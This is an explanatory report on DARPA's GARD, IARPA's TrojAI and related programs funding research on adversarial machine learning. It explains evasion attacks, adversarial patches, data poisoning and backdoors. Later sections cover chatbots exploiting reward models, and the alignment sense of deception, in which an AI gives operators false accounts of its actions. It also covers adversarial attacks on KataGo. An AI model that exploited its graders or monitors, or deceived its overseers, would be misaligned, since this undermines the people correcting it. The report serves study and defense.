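# Military and intelligence agency funding of adversarial machine learning, including DARPA's GARD program

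## Attacks on machine-learning models and the agencies that fund research on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail and how defenders can prevent it. Developers train a machine-learning model on labeled examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. An attacker can tamper with the data or the model before it goes into use, or alter the inputs the finished model receives. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown by 2014 that whoever controls a model's input can manipulate the model.

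Since 2019, United States defense and intelligence agencies have paid universities and companies to study both vulnerabilities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) went first, with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) published the solicitation for its own program, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), three months later. DARPA returned to the subject in 2025 with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER).

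### Computing an adversarial example

Suppose a drone photographs a road with a truck on it, and a detector, a vision model that marks the objects it finds, should report the truck. Let $x$ be the picture, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each color at each pixel. Let $\theta$ be the detector's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ its output, and $y$ the correct answer, which is the truck and its location. The loss function $L$ is small when the output matches the correct answer and large when it doesn't. Training adjusts $\theta$ over many pictures to reduce $L$.

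An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, and the usual way to find one is to attack this problem:

$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le e$$

The attacker looks for the change $d$, no larger than the budget $e$, that makes the detector's error as large as possible. The bars around $d$ stand for its size, which can be measured in different ways. A common measure is the largest change to any single number in the list. Under that measure, $e=4$ means that no color value moves by more than 4 steps out of 255, which most people would not notice.

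Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, but the method used to train networks gives a good approximate answer. Training uses the gradient, which measures how much $L$ would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The attacker instead computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the picture's pixels, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises $L$, cuts back any total change from the original that exceeds $e$, and repeats from the new picture. After some tens of rounds, the truck looks the same to a person, but the detector's confidence in it may have dropped from near certainty to almost nothing.

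A simplified detector helps explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose its "truck" score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each value by 2 can move every one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 2 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 2,000 points. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about 6 points. Real detectors are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum when the input changes only slightly. Good performance in rain, blur or static is therefore weak evidence of good performance under attack. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* (2019), the GARD solicitation, left general noise robustness out of the program because an attacker can reliably produce an input that a noise model treats as too improbable to matter.

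### Evasion, patches and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model without touching its training. DARPA observed in 2019 that most of the early research edited digital images already inside the system. The driver of the truck can't access the drone's image files, but can put an adversarial patch on the truck. This is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a vision model misread or miss an object. The attacker limits the area of the patch rather than how much each pixel can change, so the change to the image, $d$, can be as large as necessary inside a square on the roof but must be zero everywhere else. Because the drone might pass at any height and in any light, the attacker maximizes the model's average error over many simulated views.

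In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described two kinds of evasion. An attacker can add noise that disrupts a classifier, or use a sticker that hides an object or causes a model to label a tank a school bus. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gave a civilian example in which a self-driving car's software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph limit.

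The gradient calculation above assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still estimate the gradient by making many small changes to a picture and watching how the score changes. The GARD solicitation also includes blind or transfer attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it. The attacker typically builds a substitute detector, computes a patch that fools it, and hopes the patch also works on the real model. Keeping the real model secret does not prevent this. The model may also not stay secret, since an attacker who can query it repeatedly can sometimes build a working copy, which researchers call model stealing.

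A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. Reported success rates mean little without one. A defense that stops a standard published attack may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defense.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants corrupted examples in training data to change what the model learns. If the developers of the truck detector download a public collection of pictures to which someone has added several thousand trucks labeled "empty road", the detector will get worse at recognizing trucks. Ordinary testing tends to reveal crude sabotage of this sort.

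A backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, is harder to catch. Intelligence agencies call it a "Trojan." The attacker might paste a small orange square onto a few hundred of the trucks and give the false label only to those. The detector then finds ordinary trucks as well as any other detector would, but misses the ones with an orange square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, IARPA's public page for its program, gives the example of a classifier that sorts soldiers from civilians and treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will become suspicious.

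Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can compromise a model by designing its architecture maliciously or by directly changing its weights after training (Resilience Media, 2026). The buyer of a finished model may see none of this happen. Developers often further train models that others have published, and IARPA warns that a backdoor could survive that extra training.

An orange square and an adversarial patch might look much alike on the roof of a truck, but the patch exploits a flaw in a model that its developers trained honestly, while the square works because someone built a response to it into the model. Adversarial examples exist for practically any undefended network, so there is little point in asking whether a given model has them. A backdoor, at least in principle, is either present in a given model or not, and TrojAI began as an attempt to find out which.

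### Adversarial training

The best-known defense against evasion puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, looks for weights that make the worst-case error small:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

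The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training pictures. Read from the inside out, the formula describes a developer who takes a picture of a truck, runs the attack to find the most damaging $d$ within the budget, adjusts the weights so that the detector gets that damaged picture right, and then moves on to the next picture. GARD's documents call this the "Madry defense", after the computer scientist Aleksander Madry.

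DARPA's solicitation describes the strengths and weaknesses of adversarial training. The defense should hold against any attack algorithm whose changes stay within the budget, including algorithms not yet invented. But if each attack takes ten gradient calculations, training takes about eleven times as much computation as before. The protection covers only the measure of size that the developer chose in advance, so a detector trained against changes of up to 4 steps per color value has no guaranteed protection against a patch that completely repaints one percent of the picture. Training also only approximates the inner maximum, so a stronger attack within the same budget may still cause a larger error than any found during training.

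### The four agencies

DARPA, founded in 1958, is the Defense Department's agency for early, speculative research. Turek told DefenseScoop that its mission is to "prevent and create strategic surprise", and DARPA officials said that about 70 percent of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. IARPA does a similar job for the intelligence agencies, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It still funds AI research, though its interests have shifted. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) lists new programs on circuit design, satellite data, coded language, locating videos by their sound, and assessing neurological conditions from video. None of the five is about attacks on models.

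The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) puts AI into use for the Pentagon. Its programs include the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform built by Palantir. The office dates from December 2021, and in August 2025 it announced its move under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief (CDAO, 2025). According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the department changed the name on November 13, 2026, after an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing programs continue. This report uses the name CDAO because everything written about GARD's hand-over does.

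The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and standards. In TrojAI it served as a tester, hosting the public leaderboard and releasing AI models for researchers to examine. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* also offers models that the program built but did not use, with a warning that some may be badly trained.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on adversarial robustness, AI interpretability and AI control with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) cites that call in a report on AI Forge, an initiative to support security research that DARPA expects commercial laboratories to neglect.

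### How a program runs

DARPA and IARPA fund outside teams to do the research rather than doing it in their own laboratories. A program manager, usually a scientist serving for a few years, defines a problem and publishes a solicitation inviting teams to bid. Hava Siegelmann did this for GARD. DARPA met prospective bidders on February 6, 2019, published the solicitation on February 12 and closed it on April 11. Managers often leave before their programs finish, and by December 2021 Bruce Draper was running GARD (DARPA, 2021).

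The GARD solicitation divided the work into two technical areas, one for the theory and algorithms of defense and one for the testbed that would measure them. DARPA did not let any organization win in both areas, so that nobody would build the test for their own defense. One of the funded teams, called performers, was Intel, which announced a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Intel, 2020).

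DARPA planned GARD in three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, and the demands on performers rose with each phase. A separate Government Evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the evaluations. Performers had to give DARPA quarterly technical reports, source code and publications. IARPA organized TrojAI similarly, with ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as prime performers. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories did the testing.

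In the final stage, called "transition", DARPA released GARD's tools as open-source software and gave some of them to CDAO, which could adapt them for military use. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program was due to be over. It is harder to trace what happened to the tools after that, because outsiders have few people to ask. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the renamed office's website lists only two of its leaders and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

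### Two meanings of "deception"

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Alignment researchers are often concerned with failures in which a capable system pursues some other goal, even without an outside attacker.

The agencies funding this research treat deception as something an outsider does to a model through its inputs or its data. "The goal is to fool an AI system", Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. Alignment researchers generally use the word for a model that misleads the people in charge of it, for example by behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. The patch on the truck is deception in DARPA's sense. An AI agent that gave its operators a false account of its own actions would be deceptive in the alignment sense, a problem GARD did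 not cover because it focused on manipulated inputs. Backdoors fall between the two senses, since a backdoored model also passes its tests and misbehaves later, but does so because an attacker planted the behavior.

The programs at issue, in order of their start:

- GARD (DARPA, 2019–2024): general defenses against altered inputs and poisoned training data.
- TrojAI (IARPA, solicitation 2019, research from 2020, final report January 2026): detection, and later removal, of backdoors in finished models, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recount.
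- SABER (DARPA, from 2025): a red team, meaning a group with authority to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones, on the 24-month schedule in Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*.

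## The defense funders' case: robustness as protection against deception

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's solicitation for the program, begins by describing an arms race that attackers were winning. One group of researchers would publish a defense, and another would publish an attack that got around it. Attacks were also becoming easier because newer ones required less knowledge of the target. According to DARPA, researchers were becoming discouraged. They had begun to suspect that defending a model was much harder than attacking it, and recent theory suggested that deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern vision systems, would always be vulnerable to attack.

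Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, said in DARPA's launch announcement that developers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities", and were now building machine learning into critical infrastructure. She described attack methods as still in their infancy and wanted defenses in place before those methods became destructive enough to cause chaos.

DARPA had two complaints about the defenses that existed in 2019. The first was that most were designed to stop a single attack. Suppose a defender notices that a published attack leaves a faint texture on the drone's pictures of the truck, and blurs every picture to remove it. The next attacker includes the blur in the gradient calculation and finds a change that survives it. The second complaint was about adversarial training, which avoided this problem but was slow and protected only against the kind of change the developer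 had chosen in advance.

DARPA therefore asked for a theory of what makes models vulnerable, for defense algorithms that cover whole classes of threat, and for tests based on realistic scenarios. It refused to fund research that dealt only with particular attacks. It also thought the way researchers measured robustness was too simple to be a good guide to security.

DARPA framed its goal so that a defense could be useful even if some attack will always succeed. Bidders had to state which scenarios their algorithms could handle, what resources they would need, and where they would fail. The testbed would then help users pick the most effective defense for their situation and resources. On this view, a defense is worth having if it forces the truck's driver to cover the whole roof instead of one corner, even though a big enough pattern still works. Siegelmann set a much higher bar in the announcement,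 saying that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". The solicitation contains ambitious numerical targets but no such promise.

Siegelmann also hoped to learn from biology. The immune system recognizes, defeats and remembers attacks, and she wanted defenses with the same breadth. The solicitation welcomed such ideas but warned that resemblance to a living system would earn no credit unless the defense worked. One obvious weakness of the analogy is that a military system may not survive its first attack, whereas a body usually survives its first infection.

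### The attacks that GARD was meant to cover

The solicitation lists eleven factors that could vary between scenarios, and DARPA wanted defenses general enough to handle them in combination. Many of the factors address common shortcomings in research at the time.

Attackers could have white-box access, black-box access or almost no information. DARPA took particular interest in the last case, the blind attack, because few researchers had studied it and because hiding the model doesn't protect against it. Attackers could also know more or less about the training data and about the job the system does. For example, an attacker who knows that the drone's detections are used to count the vehicles in a convoy could throw off the count by making the detector report three trucks, without having to hide the real one.

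Attacks could come during training, through data poisoning, or afterwards, through evasion. Each team chose whether to defend against one or both, and DARPA encouraged work on backdoors that attackers plant through poisoned data.

Some defenses worked only by protecting the digital image once it was inside the system. They do not stop physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign, because the alteration is already in the image the camera captures. DARPA called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems" and planned at least one physical test in each phase of the program, with the remaining tests using digital images or simulations.

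DARPA also wanted researchers to look beyond photographs. Every team had to defend models that read still images, using datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labeled pictures, and then add audio, video or both. Later phases would add depth or infrared cameras and combinations of sensors. Audio had the least existing research, and DARPA knew of no published physical attacks on audio models and no defenses. Combining sensors can help the defender, because a pattern on a truck's roof doesn't alter the sound of its engine. It may also give an attacker a second input to target, and DARPA expected attacks on several sensors at once, though none had been published.

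Researchers studying attacks tended to assume unlimited computing power. In practice an attacker may have a few hours and a limited number of queries, and a drone has limited battery power and a fraction of a second to respond. DARPA required teams to analyze the time and computation their algorithms used. A defense that restored nearly all of a model's accuracy could still count as a poor result if it took too much time or computation to run.

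Most defenses in 2019 were fixed, and DARPA asked for ones that adapt as the attack changes. In the later phases, a defended system could also choose what data to collect. A drone whose first reading is uncertain could circle a truck and look again from the side, where a patch computed for an overhead view may fail. DARPA extended the program past classifiers to models that locate objects, predict events or make decisions, and to machine-learning methods other than deep networks.

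GARD barred the teams building defenses from inventing new attacks for their research, a rule that is hard to reconcile with DARPA's arms-race argument. The program would rely on published attacks, and the team building the testbed would add new ones as they appeared, adapting them to the test scenarios where necessary. But in the arms race DARPA described, adaptive attacks defeat defenses, and the literature would not yet contain such an attack on a new defense. A new defense could therefore score well mainly because nobody had tried hard to break it. The solicitation does not explain the rule. DARPA may not have wanted to pay for new attack methods in a program whose results it expected to publish, though that is a guess.

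### The exclusions

The solicitation also names six kinds of work that were out of scope. Together they mark the limits of what DARPA meant by deception.

DARPA excluded general robustness to noise because random noise is a poor stand-in for an attacker. This also keeps fog, dust and unfamiliar camera angles out of the program, though they can do as much damage as an enemy. *AI Security*, an excerpt from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book on attacks against machine learning, describes an experimental Air Force model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. Without any deception, its accuracy fell from about 90 percent to perhaps 25 percent in field tests, because it had been trained only on missiles at an oblique angle and the missiles in the field were vertical. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the solicitation's introduction, where DARPA said GARD would make systems robust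 to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation".

DARPA left privacy attacks out of GARD, including data theft and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by studying a model's answers. Such an attack can expose a patient's medical records even if every answer the model gives is correct, so it isn't the kind of failure GARD addressed. The two problems overlap when an attacker steals a working copy of the truck detector and can then take as long as they need to compute patches against it. GARD's teams had to defend against an attacker with that much knowledge, but they weren't responsible for preventing the theft.

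The same goes for ordinary cybersecurity. If an intruder breaks into the drone's computer and deletes the truck from its report, the detector has still worked perfectly. DARPA wanted to study the weaknesses that the model itself introduces, and thought other programs could better deal with the rest. Matt Turek made the same distinction five years later at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. DefenseScoop reported him saying that AI systems inherit all the vulnerabilities of software and also have some of their own. Either kind of flaw could hide the truck from a commander, so even complete success at GARD would have supplied only part of the protection.

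DARPA listed detection among the things a defense could do, since a system that recognizes an attack early can take countermeasures, such as cutting itself off from further input. But it would not fund methods that only detected attacks. A detector that flags a suspicious pattern on the roof still doesn't show whether there's a truck underneath. An attacker may even be content to set off the detector, because a cheap sticker that makes the drone disregard its camera also keeps the truck from being identified.

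DARPA excluded game theory, AI strategy and "agent models" from GARD because it considered them broad problems in themselves. Teams could use methods from those fields if they showed that the methods helped with manipulated inputs. They could also propose defenses for systems that make decisions in real time or act with considerable autonomy. But GARD would not fund general research on how opponents reason about each other or how an AI system behaves as an agent. In practice, the program defined the attacker by capabilities such as access, computation and patch size, and mostly left out the attacker's motives and likely responses to a given defense.

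Bruce Draper took over GARD shortly before the research began, when his predecessor left unexpectedly. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, an interviewer asked him whether GARD looked at dangerous uses of AI. Draper answered that harmful uses of a system that works correctly were a matter for regulators and policy experts. GARD dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it should.

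### Military examples in a non-military program

The remaining exclusion covers attacks on military or other government systems and extending the work to military datasets. DARPA called GARD a basic research program into the characteristics and limits of machine learning. The test scenarios would not imitate any particular Defense Department system. Teams could add another type of sensor, but sensors specific to the department were "not the focus".

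The publicity in 2019 matched this. In the announcement, Siegelmann talked about manufacturing, medicine and self-driving cars, and used the altered stop sign as the example of an attack. By 2024 the examples had changed, and at that year's think-tank event Turek spoke of an algorithm mistaking a tank for a school bus. In budget documents that DefenseScoop quoted in its report on the event, the Pentagon warned that deception attacks could let adversaries take control of autonomous systems, and described GARD as producing AI "suitable for use in adversarial environments".

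Nothing in these statements is false. Turek was describing a class of attack and did not say that GARD had tested its defenses on tanks. DARPA's position is that the program would develop general methods on public data, and that CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, could then customize the tools for military needs. But the tank example could easily lead a reader to think that the program had defended something like a military target-recognition system, and the solicitation rules that out.

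The argument depends on the customizing step working, and there are reasons to doubt that this step is routine. The Air Force's missile model failed after a simple change of angle. A defense that works on ordinary photographs faces at least as large a change when it is applied to infrared images taken from several miles up, and an opponent will be looking for any weaknesses that change creates. DARPA officials seem to have known that GARD would not settle the matter. In January 2022 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related program, which it did not name, would "address the military more specifically". SABER, DARPA's red-team program, did not start until 2025.

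Barring military data did make GARD's research easier to publish. DARPA expected bidders to do fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it did not plan to restrict publication. But it reserved the right to restrict any project likely to reveal how military systems perform, and research on real targeting data would probably have triggered those restrictions. Since universities developed most of GARD's defense algorithms, and academic careers depend on publishing, a program built around military data would have appealed much less to the researchers DARPA wanted. It would also have left DARPA with little to release publicly.

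### Draper's argument for giving the tools away

DARPA released GARD's software to anyone in any country, an odd choice for a military agency developing defenses. Draper gave the fullest justification in his interview with the Open Source Initiative, an organization that promotes freely reusable software.

He described DARPA's mission as protecting the United States and the free world more generally, which an enemy could harm without attacking the armed forces. He asked listeners to imagine a city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could fool these privately owned cars could cause crashes all over the city and bring it to a standstill. Defending only military systems would not prevent such an attack.

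Draper also argued that AI might avoid repeating the history of computer security if good defenses reached developers before large-scale attacks began. Engineers connected the world's computers before they had thought much about malicious users, and the people who defend those computers have been catching up ever since. In 2023, AI was not yet as widespread. Draper used the word "inoculate" but then decided it was too strong.

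He thought the danger was already visible. He said that academic papers on the subject appeared around 2015, and that as early as 2017 malware makers had fooled a company's AI-based malware detector and attacked its customers. He gave no details of the damage. Whether such attacks are common outside the laboratory is a separate dispute, and one example told from memory does little to settle it.

Draper argued for worldwide release because companies buy software from one another across borders, so safe American software is of limited use if the Canadian software connected to it is vulnerable. He also made the political argument that open societies do well when individuals have power, which open software gives them.

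GARD's toolkit includes the standard attacks along with the defenses, so a skeptic might object that releasing it helps attackers. Draper did not address this objection in the interview, but there is a partial answer in the solicitation. Most of the attacks were already public, because GARD relied on published ones. GARD's defenses also had to survive white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, so a defense that could be broken just by publishing it would not meet the program's own standard.

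Draper also suggested that Silicon Valley had done little to defend AI against deception because most AI products were not critical to safety. A bad film recommendation is an inconvenience, but a car that loses its brakes is "a completely different story". Companies would have a reason to invest once their products became dangerous, but that might be too late. By 2026, DARPA had grouped adversarial robustness with interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does) and AI control (methods for keeping a system within the limits its operators set). Its *AI Forge* (2026) gives a more general reason for industry's neglect, which is that problems peculiar to military and intelligence work have no immediate commercial payoff. Both claims come from an agency explaining why it should spend money, but the incentive they describe is real enough.

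Draper's expectations for the defenses were more modest than those in the 2019 announcement. He did not think any one defense could be perfect forever. Cybersecurity had never produced such a "silver bullet", and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He wanted many developers to share a set of software interfaces, so that when somebody published a new attack, a whole community would look for a defense and everyone on those interfaces could download it quickly. The solicitation treats the arms race as a problem that better theory might solve, but Draper expected it to continue and wanted defenders to respond faster.

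He also acknowledged that theory lagged behind practice, and said he envied cryptographers, who can say how much security a longer key provides. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, told Siva Kumar and Anderson that operating system designers want an attack on the system's protections to have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, attackers beat machine-learning models with state-of-the-art defenses in roughly half of their attempts. The two figures measure rather different things, and the second depends heavily on the threat model, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

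Without a theory, judging robustness depends more on measurement. Draper hoped GARD's testing software would show regulators and insurers how much risk a system carries and how much accuracy its developers give up for extra robustness. He thought a film recommender could be released with weak defenses, but he wanted rules for safety-critical systems, though not so many that they would cripple the industry.

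### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also made the case. Congress set up the commission in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of its March 2021 final report, lists five threats that adversaries had developed or soon would. One was "adversarial AI", and the others were AI-driven propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks and engineered biology.

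The commissioners wrote that the threat was "not hypothetical" and already affected commercial systems. They said that engineers had treated protection as an afterthought and that only three of 28 organizations in a recent survey had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A footnote includes an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went to security.

These claims rest on less evidence than one might expect from a national commission. The estimate of 1 percent comes from a 2019 article by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The survey is small, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar co-wrote both it and the Microsoft article that the commission cites for its statement that attacks were already happening. Two years later he and Hyrum Anderson quoted that statement in their book to support the same warning. The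 warning may well be right, but the commission and the book should not count as independent sources for it.

The commission also used a broader definition than GARD did, covering model theft and the exploitation of ordinary software flaws, both of which DARPA had excluded. Its remedies were broader too. It asked every agency to work out how attackers could target its important AI systems, and it recommended dedicated red teams to try to break them. Because experts were scarce, it suggested that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies share red teams across the government.

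The research recommendation comes in a later chapter, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, where the commissioners called for more federal spending on AI security and robustness. They treated vulnerability to attack as one weakness among several, along with bias and a tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions. They also wanted systems whose parts check their own inputs, so that one failure does less damage. They worried mainly that if AI systems are unreliable, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's cyber policy chief, expressing a similar worry, that if an adversary can introduce any uncertainty into a decision that AI supports, "we're kind of dead in the water".

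This gives the funders a motive beyond preventing accidents. Robustness would allow the armed forces to use more AI, including commercial products that they did not build and can't easily inspect. Draper raised the same problem when he asked how a buyer could vet a commercial system.

The government was more eager to follow the commission's advice on adopting AI than its advice on securing it. Siva Kumar and Anderson write that Congress put more than 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021, and that departments from Veterans Affairs to the Internal Revenue Service began adopting AI, but that very few public or private bodies invested in securing it. They credit the commission with helping Jane Pinelis, who led AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had been trying to persuade the Pentagon to take attacks on its models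 seriously. After the commission's warnings, she got more money for the work.

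## What alignment researchers want from robustness, and why some rank it low

Alignment researchers study robustness too, but mostly for reasons that DARPA and IARPA don't give. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who has broken many published defenses, gave a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In it he showed a picture of a cat that an attacker had altered slightly so that a classifier labeled it guacamole with 99 percent confidence. "This is not a real threat," he said, since nobody is going to try to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole. He showed it because he thinks it illustrates how easily someone can make machine-learning models in general work badly in settings that matter.

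For many alignment researchers, those settings include any in which one model trains, grades or monitors another. A model that learns from a grader it can fool will tend to learn to fool it. Others think the larger danger is a capable system that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and defending such a system against hostile inputs doesn't change its aims. Both groups can agree that models are easy to fool and still disagree about how much fixing that would help.

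### A model that grades another model

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called for much of the same robustness research as GARD's 2019 solicitation. Unlike GARD, it also counted rare accidents as a robustness problem. For example, a driver should sometimes ignore a stop sign, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and these situations can arise without an attacker.

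Alignment researchers argue that developers often can't write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The system gets better at raising the measurement but may fail to achieve the goal. In one boat-racing game, a program trained on its score earned a very high score without finishing the race, even though it drove the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats.

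The proxy may itself be a neural network. To train a chatbot, developers commonly collect people's ratings of sample answers, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Let $z$ be an answer, $R(z)$ its real quality and $\epsilon(z)$ the reward model's error on it. Training looks for chatbot weights $\phi$ that solve

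$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\phi}\big[R(z)+\epsilon(z)\big]$$

The chatbot can raise this sum by giving better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates, and nothing in the formula favors the better answers. Searching for overrated answers is much like the gradient attack on the truck detector, with the chatbot's answer in place of the picture, though it can happen without anyone intending harm. The attacker had to stay within a budget $e$, but the chatbot has no such limit unless the developers add one.

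A reward model can be very accurate on average and still fail in this way. Suppose it rates almost every answer correctly but gives a perfect score to one worthless answer in 10,000. A developer who checks 100 answers at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding a bad one. A training process that tries 100,000 answers and reinforces the highest scorers has a more than 99.99 percent chance of finding one. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues wanted reward models that withstand adversaries, along with regular tests for loopholes.

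In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI applied the argument to most of the field's plans. He distinguished the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. For each plan, he gave what he called subjective estimates of how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much it would gain.

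Gleave rated training on a reward model as high risk, along with scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, for example by debating each other. Under either method, a main system that fools the helper gets a higher reward. He rated imitation learning, where the system copies human examples, as low to medium risk because there is no score to inflate, though he noted that it is limited to around human ability. He gave the same rating to tools that inspect a model without training it. The model gets no direct reward for fooling the tool, but developers can still indirectly select for models that fool it if they use the results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings.

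All of this depends on the helpers being exploitable. Gleave's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system that did anything nontrivial. With DiffPure, a leading defense at the time, an image classifier got 74 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, but only 43 percent when an attacker could change each color value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Gleave and colleagues had already used the game of Go to test whether more capable systems outgrow such failures.

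### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent trying to beat it. KataGo also searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough to make a strong KataGo network superhuman.

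The team trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which researchers call gray-box access. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by tricking the program into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

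A new adversary attacked the patched program and found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack used 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, a level well beyond the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent, though over only 50 games.

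Both adversaries play Go so poorly that human amateurs beat them. But a Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded with light adversarial training. From December 2022 they started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program and brought its win rate back to 47 percent.

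Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied the question using later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training, and their own defenses. One defense consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. In each round, about 18 percent of the program's practice games were against the adversary, a far larger share than KataGo's developers had used.

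| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defense | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
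| KataGo, December 2023, same defense | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defense | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program after nine rounds of defense | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program after nine rounds of defense | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture its play relied on. The attack took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

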